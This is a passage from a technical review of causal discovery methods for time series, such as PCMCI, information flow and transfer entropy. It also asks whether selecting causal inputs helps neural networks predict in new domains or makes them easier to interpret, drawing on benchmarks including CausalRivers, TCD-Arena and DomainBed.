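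The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so over a long run the state (x, y, z) is as common as (−x, −y, z). The covariance of z with x and with y is therefore zero, and so is the linear information flow between z and each of them, however strongly they interact.

When the group replaced x with x², both methods found strong links in both directions between x² and z. The link from x to z is true, but the reverse link is false, because the rate of change of x² is 20xy − 20x², which does not contain z. The group presents the replacement as a way for linear methods to detect nonlinear causes, but it created the false link as well as revealing the true one, and it required knowing which variable to square.

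#### The climate indices

Docquier and colleagues also applied both methods to real data, using 864 months of eight climate indices from the Atlantic and Pacific. Both methods detected an influence of El Niño on temperatures in the North Pacific, and of the Arctic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure around the pole, on temperatures in the North Pacific and the tropical Atlantic. Both also detected a two-way link between the temperature of the North Atlantic and that of its tropical part. These two indices partly measure the same water, so agreement between the methods does not prove causation.

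In the PCMCI results, with lags of up to 11 months, El Niño was the main driver and influenced six of the other seven indices. In the information flow results, the main driver was the Arctic Oscillation, and El Niño influenced only two indices. A modeller choosing inputs to predict North Atlantic temperature would include El Niño and leave out the Arctic Oscillation with PCMCI, and do the opposite with information flow. Nobody knows the true graph, and Docquier and colleagues recommend neither method over the other. They encourage climate researchers to use several.

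### When two causes share one bit

Transfer entropy has a different problem, which remains even with unlimited data. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, illustrate it with two series of zeros and ones. X(t) is a fair coin toss at every step, Y starts with a fair coin toss, and

Y(t+1) = X(t) XOR Y(t),

which is 1 if X(t) and Y(t) differ and 0 if they are equal. Someone who knows only the past of X can't predict the next Y better than chance, and the same is true of someone who knows only the past of Y. Someone who knows both can predict it perfectly. The transfer entropy is therefore

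H(Y(t+1) | past of Y) − H(Y(t+1) | past of X and Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

This suggests that a full bit flows from X to Y. But starting with the past of X and then adding the past of Y also removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, so the same reasoning would attribute the bit to Y. The bit comes from the two pasts together. James and colleagues conclude that conditioning on a variable removes the information that two sources share, but adds information that only their combination provides, which they call synergy. Conditioning therefore does not subtract the variable's influence, although people often assume it does.

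In their second example, X and Y are both coin tosses and Z(t+1) = X(t) XOR Y(t). The transfer entropy from either one to Z is now zero, although together they determine Z completely. Causation entropy, which also conditions on the third series, assigns one bit to each, for a total of two bits, although Z has only one bit of uncertainty.

The objection applies to transfer entropy, causation entropy and directed information, which is essentially a sum of transfer entropies. James and colleagues suspect that it also applies to Granger causality and to a measure that uses interventions. They admit that their examples may look pathological, but say similar failures occur in Gaussian systems.

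The objection matters less for choosing inputs than for measuring flow. In the first example, X is a parent of Y and a network needs both series to predict Y, so keeping inputs with positive transfer entropy is the right choice. The risk is in ranking inputs by their scores or testing them one at a time. In the second example, PC1 would remove both causes of Z in its first round, even with a perfect nonlinear test, because neither is related to Z on its own.

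James and two co-authors later proposed intrinsic transfer entropy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) explains that this measure excludes synergy. It would be a poor rule for choosing inputs because it would give X a score of zero in the first example.

The measure that Liang prefers to transfer entropy doesn't attribute the shared bit in the first example to X alone, but it fails to detect any influence of X on Y. Y has one bit of entropy at every step whether X varies or is frozen, so the measured flow from X to Y is zero.

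### Hidden confounders, cancellation and nonlinearity

Liang claims progress on hidden confounders, based on the principle of nil causality and the theorem that transforming the other variables leaves the flow unchanged. But hiding a variable removes information that a transformation such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps. In the earlier example with three series, omitting the common driver produced false flows. The perfect scores in the six-variable system do not support the claim either, because the confounder was among the measured series.

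Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues (2025), in *CausalDynamics*, measured how much hidden confounders hurt other methods. They simulated networks of ten units in which chaotic systems or regular oscillations drive the rest, and scored the methods by AUROC, on which guessing scores 50%. Hidden confounders lowered the score of PCMCI+, the version of PCMCI that allows effects within a time step, from 68% to 56%. The score of DYNOTEARS, which fits all the links at once and allows no loops, fell from 66% to 49%.

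Faithfulness fails, for example, in a room with a good thermostat. Cold weather and the heating both affect the room's temperature, but the thermostat balances them so well that the temperature is almost unrelated to either, so an independence test would remove both causes.

The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence, assumes that the strengths of the links are independent of each other. In a thermostat they are not, because it is designed to make their effects cancel. Near-cancellation can also hide a cause when data are limited. In 864 months of independent data, a test at the 5% level would detect a partial correlation of 0.05 only about a third of the time. Faithfulness is also untestable, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) note in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*.

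Proponents point to versions of their methods designed for nonlinear effects. PCMCI can use conditional mutual information instead of partial correlation, and Pires and others have published a nonlinear estimate of information flow. But nonlinear methods have not solved the problem in general. Herdeanu and colleagues also tested seven methods on 59 chaotic systems of three variables each, and all scored between 43% and 51%. One of the seven was the neural Granger method of Tank and colleagues, which had done well on a chaotic system in its developers' tests.

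Neural Granger scored 49% or 50% in every experiment in this benchmark, so its settings may not have suited the data. Herdeanu and colleagues observe that methods needing little tuning did better overall. The need for tuning is a serious practical drawback for a modeller who doesn't know the true links and so can't tell which settings are right.

In the El Niño model, every method had an AUROC of 49% to 51%, no better than guessing. The paper says the methods did well on climate data, where precision–recall scores were around 81% or higher, but these scores are high even for guesses when most of the possible links exist.

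### Simulations that reveal the answer

Simulated tests can also make a method look better than it is. Reisach and colleagues found that in many of them, sorting the variables by variance is enough to recover most of the causal order.

Suppose that A causes B, with B = wA + e. The variance of B is then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(e).

Some of B's variance comes from A and some from B's own noise, so B varies more than A unless w is small or the noise in B is weak. The effect builds up along a chain of causes. Simulations often draw w at random between 0.5 and 2, with either sign, so two-thirds of the time its absolute value exceeds 1, which is enough to make B vary more than A. In Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations, the variance rose from cause to effect along more than 94% of directed paths.

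Methods that minimise squared error can exploit this pattern even if nobody designed them to. Let B = 1.5A + e, where A and e are independent and have variance 1, so B has variance 3.25. A graph in which A causes B leaves an error of 1 for A, which has no parent, and 1 for B, a total of 2. The reverse graph leaves 3.25 for B and 0.31 for A, a total of 3.56, so the method chooses the correct direction. But converting A from centimetres to millimetres raises its variance to 100. The totals are then 101 for the correct graph and 34 for the reverse, so the method chooses the wrong direction.

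Reisach and colleagues built a deliberately naive method to show how much variance matters. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses the lasso to predict each one from those before it. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that learn a graph by gradient descent. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. In real measurements of proteins in cells, variance rose along only 57% of the causal paths, close to the 50% expected by chance, so success in such simulations may not carry over to real data.

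The criticism applies to methods that, like NOTEARS, combine squared error with a no-loops condition. CASTLE and the Markov blanket search by Ling and colleagues use the same condition, so their tests on simulated data need a variance-sorting baseline. The criticism doesn't apply to partial correlations, which don't depend on units, or to Liang's estimate, which doesn't either because the units of the source cancel.

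Rescaling the variables only partly fixes the problem. In a chain of causes, each variable inherits a larger share of its variance than the one before it, so the correlations between neighbours tend to increase along the chain and still reveal its direction. Causality 4 Climate, a 2019 time-series competition, had a related flaw. The size of a regression coefficient revealed whether a causal link existed, and ordinary regression on the raw data beat the causal discovery algorithms.

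### Rivers as a test with real data

Real data with known causes avoid these flaws. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) provides five years of measurements, taken every 15 minutes at 1,160 river stations in eastern Germany and Bavaria. Water flows from each station to the next one downstream, so the map of the rivers gives the true links. Finding these links from the measurements is still hard, because rain can fall on several stations at once, which makes it a hidden confounder. Water also travels faster when the river is high, so the delay between cause and effect keeps changing.

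They compared established methods with simple rules. One rule ignores time altogether and assumes that the station with the larger average flow lies downstream. Another looks for the delay at which two stations are most strongly correlated and takes whichever one leads as the cause. The table gives the AUROC for groups of stations in eastern Germany:

| Method | Any five connected stations | Five in a single chain | Five with a hidden confounder | Ten from two separate groups |
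|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger river is downstream | 75% | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| Lagged correlation | 71% | 67% | 59% | 66% |
| Linear Granger | 80% | 75% | 72% | 82% |
| PCMCI with a linear test | 65% | 74% | 64% | 80% |
| CDMI, a nonlinear neural method | 78% | 65% | 71% | 75% |
| DYNOTEARS | 61% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

On the largest set, with more than 7,500 groups of five stations, PCMCI did worse than both simple rules. Linear Granger was the most reliable method, but led the river-size rule by only five to seven points. In single chains, a version of that rule linking each station only to the next larger river scored 77%, ahead of linear Granger. All these scores are somewhat inflated, because Stein and colleagues reported each method at its best settings, which they could identify only by knowing the answers.

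PCMCI may have done poorly for the same reason it failed in the two-variable system, since river flow changes slowly. Rain probably lowers its scores too. In a smaller set of 42 stations, PCMCI scored 60% on the full five years and 69% on a month with almost no rain.

Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), from the same group in Jena, then tested ten methods in *TCD-Arena* on simulated data that broke the methods' assumptions in 33 ways, including hidden confounders, cancelling effects, nonlinear links and missing values. They ran the methods about 30 million times. The score is the number of wrong links divided by the number of true ones, so lower is better and a method that reports no links scores 1. On average PCMCI scored 0.60, about the same as plain lagged correlation at 0.58. Linear Granger scored 0.42. VarLiNGAM, which adds effects within a time step to the linear Granger model, was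 the best single method at 0.41.

These systems had only five or seven variables, though Runge and colleagues designed PCMCI for dozens or hundreds. The scores also use each method's best threshold, so they don't measure how well a method keeps false links to a chosen rate. Still, the results give little reason to prefer PCMCI's independence tests to ordinary regression on past values.

Allowing too short a delay did more harm than most choices of method. When the true delays reached three or four steps but the methods could look back only one or two, linear Granger's score worsened from 0.42 to 0.78. Allowing too long a delay did much less harm. A weighted combination of methods also helped, scoring 0.36, which supports Docquier and colleagues' advice to use several. However, Stein and colleagues learned the weights from simulated data with known links and the same kinds of violation, which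 a user with a new problem would not have.

Not every benchmark favours simple methods. In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that deep learning methods did best overall in most of their eight scenarios with broken assumptions. The choice of settings could explain part of the disagreement between benchmarks. In *TCD-Arena*, the neural method NTS-NOTEARS scored 0.45 at its best settings but 0.63 on average over all the settings tried, while VarLiNGAM's score hardly changed.

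Newer methods have also done better on the rivers. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) describes a network that learns to recognise causal links from simulated series and is then fine-tuned for real tasks. It scored 84% to 88% on four sets of river stations, compared with 75% to 81% for linear Granger and 62% to 74% for PCMCI. In the original benchmark, fine-tuning an older network of this kind on Bavarian rivers improved its results in eastern Germany. Fine-tuning is promising where similar systems with known causes exist, but a modeller choosing inputs for a climate or hospital model rarely has such a system to use.

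The true causes are still hard to find when there are more stations or when measurements are missing. *SC3D* (2026) reports that DYNOTEARS and neural Granger performed much worse with 20 stations than with 10. In *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025), the best method had an F1 score of only 0.46 with 10 stations and a fifth of the measurements removed.

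*CausalRivers*, *TCD-Arena* and *CausalDynamics* did not test Liang–Kleeman information flow. Linear Granger's good results are indirect evidence for it, because the two methods' significance tests are almost the same when the data include enough lags. These results do not support ranking inputs by the size of the flow.

Some developers now try to detect broken assumptions before they trust a causal graph. *Causal-Audit* (2026) presents a framework for estimating the risk of broken assumptions in time series. *AutoCause* (2026) extends it by choosing an independence test to suit the data, counting how many methods support each link, and adding a comparison with non-causal models. Such checks can catch trends, gaps or strong nonlinearity, but they cannot show from the recorded data alone that no confounder is missing or that no effects cancel out.

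## Whether causal inputs predict better in new domains

Even someone who knew all the true causes of a target would still have to decide whether to leave out every other feature. The case for keeping them starts from a fact about prediction. With unlimited data, the lowest mean squared error that a model can reach with inputs X is

E[Var(Y | X)],

the average variance of the target that the inputs leave unexplained. An extra input can lower this quantity but never raise it. Dropping a feature that helps to predict the target therefore costs accuracy in the training domain. The modeller recovers the loss only if the feature's link to the target later changes so much that using it does harm, and supporters of keeping every feature think such severe shifts are rare.

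### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested this view on 16 tasks with natural differences between domains, most of them from TableShift, a collection of benchmarks for tabular data. Each task is to predict an outcome with two possible values, such as whether a person has diabetes. The features have plain meanings, so Nastl and Hardt could sort them using published research and, for the intensive care tasks, a doctor's advice:

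- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get it.

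| Task | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Different race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death in hospital | Patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
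| Correct answer in an online lesson | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

For each set of features, they trained ensembles of decision trees, ordinary neural networks, newer networks designed for tabular data, and methods meant to handle shifts. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domain. The main results come from 42,000 models.

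In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

A modeller might accept lower accuracy if it held steady between domains, so Nastl and Hardt also compared the shift gap, which is the accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy in the training domain. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all the features than with the causal ones. The causal features had the better shift gap only in predicting death in hospital, where the model simply predicted that every patient would survive.

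The shift gap is an imperfect measure of broken correlations because it also depends on how common the outcome is. In the diabetes task, a model that always predicts "no diabetes" was right about 87% of the time in the training domain and about 83% in the new one, close to the accuracy of the best models. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from diabetes being more common in the new domain rather than from the choice of features.

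More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than the majority guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. The improvement agrees with the earlier worked example, in which adding an effect of the target lowered the error unless its link to the target changed a lot.

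Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all the features works so well. If the new domain has the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the other. Dropping features then wouldn't improve a model that is already close to the best. This is true if the change in proportions depends only on the features, but it can fail if the change also depends on the outcome. Suppose that 60% of people with certain features are ill in the training domain, so the best prediction for them is "ill". If the new domain has twice as many healthy people for each ill one, the ratio of ill to healthy goes from 60:40 to 60:80, and the best prediction becomes "healthy".

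### Causal algorithms on the same tasks

Eight of the tasks had enough training domains for methods that look for invariance. On these, Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, three similar methods, and REx (risk extrapolation), which penalises differences in error between the training domains. None of the five improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy mostly fell between that of ordinary models trained on the causal features and that of ordinary models trained on the arguably causal ones. The methods may have found roughly the same features as the experts, or they may have predicted poorly for other reasons.

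Causal discovery algorithms usually returned no causes. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, the original version of PC1, did so in four of 14. For unemployment, PC selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is a result of unemployment. No set of features that these algorithms selected predicted better than the arguably causal features or the full set of features.

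The tuning may have put IRM and REx at a disadvantage. Choosing the settings by accuracy in the training domains tends to favour a weak penalty, because a penalty strong enough to remove a spurious feature lowers that accuracy. This does not affect the main comparison, because Nastl and Hardt fixed the feature sets in advance.

### The earlier result for images

How much tuning matters is clear from an earlier study of images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods on seven datasets, a collection they called DomainBed. They hid one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They also tuned every method in three ways. The table gives the accuracy in the hidden domains:

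| Data used for tuning | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary training | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way it was tuned. On the coloured digits, IRM had a large advantage only when tuned using labelled images from the hidden domain, which a modeller facing an unknown domain doesn't have. The digit scores are also averages of three tests, one for each hidden domain, and only one of these tests is the complete reversal of colour on which IRM had looked so good.

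Most of the networks in DomainBed were first trained to classify a large collection of labelled photographs. This pretraining can give a network information about the supposedly new domain, which makes every method look better at generalising than it is. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) recommends that such studies train networks from scratch or pretrain them without labels, and test them on several new domains at once.

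Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the poor results to having few training domains. A method that encourages invariance may also discard information about the target's causes. They point out that ensembles of several networks have beaten ordinary training by a large margin. Ensembles tend to keep that information, and building one doesn't require identifying the causes.

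### Missing causes and mild shifts

One reply to Nastl and Hardt is that their causal sets were not the true parents. For death in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. These features leave out every vital sign, so a model trained on them hardly tests a theory that requires all the parents.

Nastl and Hardt included the arguably causal features for this reason, and those did not predict better than the full set either. But the arguably causal features include some effects of the target, so they are not a set of parents. Nastl and Hardt also tried removing single features from the causal sets, adding single features to the arguably causal sets, and using 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, none of these sets did significantly better than the full set. These checks make it unlikely that one misclassified feature explains the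 results. They are weaker evidence against a larger mistake, because even 25 features have more than 33 million subsets. Also, no subset can include a cause that nobody measured.

Removing a feature clearly improved prediction in only one task, which was predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly in an online lesson. Models did better at new schools without the feature that records which skill the question tests, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the result. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this.

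Causal effects can differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. A model that relies only on class size would fail when moved from one state to the other, even though class size is a cause. This supports the reply, mentioned at the start, that the theory's assumptions failed in these tasks. It also weakens the practical case for causal selection, because a modeller can rarely tell in advance whether the assumptions will hold.

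A second reply is that the shifts were too mild. Nastl and Hardt accept that a causal model needs a strong shift to predict better, as in the earlier break-even example, and they found the same in their own simulations. But not all their shifts were mild. In the online lessons, the best models were right about 90% of the time at the training schools but only about 60% at the others, and models using only the causal features still did no better than models using all the features. A large fall in accuracy does not favour causal inputs unless it comes from a change in the non-causal links.

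### Benchmarks on which spurious features do no harm

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious features. They look at a pattern called accuracy on the line. Plotting many models' accuracy in the new domain against their accuracy in the training domain often gives a rising line, so the best model in one domain is also the best in the other.

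When a spurious correlation does serious harm, models that rely on it more should be more accurate in the training domain and less accurate in the new one, so this pattern should disappear. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition: the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. A benchmark on which accuracies in the two domains have a strong positive correlation therefore probably contains no such change.

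*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Testing it at another hospital would not expose the problem if most of the X-rays there also came from treated patients, because the tube would still be a good predictor.

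Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. *Spawrious* (2023) makes the related criticism that DomainBed's datasets, apart from the coloured digits, have no deliberate spurious correlations, while Waterbirds and CelebA, two popular datasets that do have them, have no unseen test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves said that in every dataset except the coloured digits, changing the domain probably does not change the relation between image and label.

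The criticism is a good reason not to treat the image results as a refutation of causal methods. It applies less directly to Nastl and Hardt, since the audit covered images and online comments, not their tabular data. Keeping only the benchmarks on which spurious features do harm also risks circularity, because methods that remove those features will naturally do better on them. The results would not show how often harmful shifts happen, and someone who prefers to use every feature could take the same audit as evidence that they are rare.

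Averages may hide some of the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down, meaning that higher accuracy in the original domain no longer predicts higher accuracy in the new one. They found such groups, and the examples in them shared recognisable features. If a model gains two points of accuracy on 90% of the examples and loses ten points on the rest, its average rises by 0.8 points. Harmful correlations could therefore be common even in datasets where average accuracy shows no harm.

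Better tests would use real events that change the non-causal links. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for such natural interventions, for example a pandemic. The kind of shift also limits attempts to find spurious features in an already trained model. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) introduces a measure of how much a model's sensitivity to each feature varies between environments. Large variation suggests a spurious feature only if the environments differ enough and the shift is mainly in the spurious features rather than the causes.

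### Choosing a model with a few labelled examples

A modeller with some labelled examples from the new domain can use them to infer which links have changed, instead of guessing. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for linear regression. The modeller trains several candidate models on plentiful data from the old domain, each with a different set of inputs that might be invariant, then uses the n labelled examples from the new domain to help choose among the models.

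The main result is that the choice is reliable if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about

log(number of candidates) / n.

A simplified case with two candidates shows where the n comes from. Suppose the better model's error is pure noise e with variance σ², and the other model's predictions are off by a further g, where g² averages Δ. On one example, their squared errors differ by

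(e − g)² − e² = g² − 2eg.

This difference has mean Δ and, when Δ is small, variance of about 4σ²Δ, so its average over n examples has a random error of about 2σ√(Δ/n). This error is smaller than Δ only if Δ is greater than 4σ²/n. With more candidates, a poor one is more likely to look good by luck, which adds the logarithm.

Take 512 candidates and 100 labelled examples. Leaving out constant factors, the best candidate must be ahead by about 0.06. The standard guarantee for simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples involves the square root of the same quantity, about 0.25. To achieve the better rate, Kostin and colleagues use a more careful procedure:

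1. Split the new examples into two halves and train a fresh model on the first half.
2. Discard the candidates whose predictions are too far from the fresh model's. If none remain, use the fresh model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into one model, and discard those whose predictions are too far from it.
4. Repeat the third step until no more candidates drop out.

Because of the second step, the procedure is never much worse than training on the new examples alone, even if every candidate is bad. With d inputs and n new examples, training on those examples alone gives an error about d/n above the optimum. When the candidates include a very good one that is well ahead of the bad ones, the number of new examples needed depends on d but not on the target error.

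Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for two candidates. If n is less than some constant divided by Δ, every algorithm will in some cases exceed the optimal error by at least Δ/8 with a fixed probability, even with unlimited data from the old domain. They leave open whether the logarithm is also necessary. Two candidates that n examples cannot distinguish differ in error by only about 1/n, which limits the harm of choosing the worse one.

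#### Which inputs to keep

Their worked example has two causes and two effects of the target:

Y = X1 + X2 + U, X3 = Y + U3, X4 = Y + U4.

The causes and the noise terms all have variance 1. In the new domain, X1, X2 and X3 each increase by an extra amount t, while the equations for Y and X4 stay the same. The mean squared errors of models trained in the old domain are:

| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
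|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and X4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Dropping X3 reduces the error once t is above about 1.2. Using only the causes gives a lower error than using every input once t is above about 2.4, but always a higher error than using the causes and X4. More generally, if there are no hidden confounders and the modeller knows the causal graph and which equations change, the best invariant set leaves out only the effects whose own equations change and everything downstream of those effects. The usual advice to keep only the parents is therefore stricter than causal theory requires.

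The last row shows the danger of knowing only some of the parents. If the training domains differed only in X1, invariant causal prediction would return X1 alone. X1 is a cause, but the error of a model that uses only X1 has no upper limit, because X2 also shifts in the new domain.

In simulations of this example with only four labelled samples, the procedure did well for small and large shifts. For medium shifts it did worse than the best invariant model, especially when it had to consider more candidates. With eight samples, it came much closer. Causal knowledge helped by shortening the list of candidates.

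#### Tests on real data

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on two sets of real measurements and report that the results support the theory. One set came from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with sensors in which experimenters can change one part at a time. They trained on three settings, took the sets of inputs that were invariant across those settings as candidates, and tested on a fourth setting. This is a fair test of causal invariance, though the device was built to have known causes.

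The other test used the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene as the target. No set of inputs passed the invariance test, which the paper attributes to the many unmeasured influences in the cells. All 512 subsets of the other nine genes therefore served as candidates. Since no causal knowledge was used to pick these candidates, success in this test supports the paper's method of choosing among models, but not causal selection. The theorems don't specifically support causal selection either, because they hold for any list of models.

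They also cite earlier work, including a 2025 study of intensive care by Malte Londschien and co-authors, where a handful of labelled examples from the new domain substantially improved the performance of causal methods relative to models trained on all the old domains together. Collecting a few such labels may therefore be a better use of effort than trying to complete the causal graph.

### Where causal selection won

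Methods designed for new domains beat ordinary training most clearly when researchers add a spurious correlation to the data and then reverse it. IRM's result on the coloured digits, with tuning on the hidden domain, is an example. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes similar tests with medical data. When an extreme correlation reversed, ordinary training did worse than chance. The methods designed for new domains improved on it, but the gains were limited and were significant only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, these methods did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

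Causal input selection made the climate simulations of Brenowitz and Bretherton and of Heuer more stable. The shift in these simulations arose more naturally, as the network's own errors changed its later inputs. Causal selection brought no comparable gain in warmer climates, where the causes themselves take new values.

For photographs, Nastl and Hardt cite promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at different locations. The background changes between locations and can be a spurious clue to the species. The advantage may depend on the method. On the same dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary training when they tuned on the training domains, but 1.8 points lower when they tuned on the hidden domain.

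Bret Nestor and co-authors trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy dropped significantly when the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, but it held up well if experts had first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, putting different measurements of the same quantity together. The new system changed how the hospital recorded its data, not what made patients ill. Grouping the entries made the inputs more stable but did not separate causes from effects, so the result is at most indirect support for choosing inputs by causal analysis.

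Nastl and Hardt also mention a well-known model from the 1990s that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could identify those who could safely be treated at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals sent them to intensive care. At home they would not get that care, so the prediction could be dangerously wrong. Choosing causal inputs would not have been enough to prevent this, although researchers have used the case to argue for causal models. Asthma affected survival in hospital through the treatment it led to, so a method that looked for causes could well have kept it as an input. The model would also have needed to represent the treatment and predict what would happen without it.

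## Whether causal selection makes a network easier to understand

Causal selection might be worth its cost even without a gain in accuracy if it made networks easier to understand. Proponents usually call the result "interpretable", a word that covers three different claims:

- **Simplicity:** the network has few parts, and each stands for something a person can name.
- **Agreement with the world:** the explanation of a prediction names real causes of the target.
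- **Faithfulness:** the explanation describes what the network computes.

A network can meet one of these standards and fail another, even if all its inputs are causes. Suppose that Y = A + B, and that A and B happen to be equal in every training example. Three small networks then fit the data perfectly:

| | A = 1, B = 1 (as in training) | A = 1, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of Y | 2 | 3 |
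| Network computing A + B | 2 | 3 |
| Network computing 2A | 2 | 2 |
| Network computing 3A − B | 2 | 1 |

The explanation "the result rises with both A and B" is true of the world, but it is faithful only to the network that computes A + B. The network that computes 2A is the simplest of the three, and "the result depends only on A" describes it faithfully but omits B, a real cause. In the network that computes 3A − B, raising B lowers the prediction, although it raises Y. Causal selection can't distinguish between these networks because A and B are both proper inputs. A lasso penalty would rule out 3A − B, but it is the same for A + B and 2A.

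Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025), in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, conflate two of the claims. They worry that users will mistake the inputs a network relies on for causes in the world. Their method, CENNET, examines each unit in the last hidden layer and lists the inputs that stay correlated with it whatever other inputs the method conditions on. This removes inputs that merely accompany the ones the unit uses, so the list should describe the network better. But if a unit uses yellow fingers to predict lung cancer, yellow fingers stay correlated with that unit even among smokers, so they stay on the list. A reader who took the list for the causes of cancer would make the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

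### Attribution maps and rankings

An attribution map scores each input by how much it contributes to a network's output. If causal selection removed a spurious input, the map cannot show a link to it, because the network's formula no longer contains it. The absence of that link is therefore not evidence in favor of causal selection. For example, no map of the causal climate networks could have shown an effect of an input that PC1 had removed, even if removing it was a mistake.

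Checking whether an explanation ranks the right variable first tests only whether it correctly identifies the cause. The fuzzy cognitive map's 87.5% success rate measures this. A program that ignored the map and looked up the cause in the dataset's failure rules would have scored 100%.

Attribution maps are also noisy and don't show how units inside the network work together, according to Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They instead weaken or cut the connections leaving a unit, measure how the output for one class of image changes, and keep the units whose effect is statistically significant. In 1,000 runs with different degrees of weakening, they found nearly the same units each time. The method could help expose a spurious input that the network relies on.

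The usual scores for attribution maps can also mislead. One common test deletes pixels from an image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. A faster fall gives the map a better score. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that pruning improved this score for vision transformers, a type of image classifier. However, the pruned networks also lost confidence faster when pixels were deleted in random order, so the score improved at least partly because these networks were more sensitive to missing pixels. Using this score to show that pruning makes a network more interpretable therefore requires comparing each map's order with a random one.

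### Sign consistency

Sign consistency concerns the information in a model's features and is not a measure of explanations, though its name may suggest one. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *When Shift Happens*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, while trying to explain why Nastl and Hardt's models did best with every feature. They attribute this to hidden confounding. If an unmeasured common cause of the features and the target shifts between domains, a non-causal feature that reflects this cause can partly stand in for it.

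They divide the information that the predictions Ŷ carry about the target Y into six terms:

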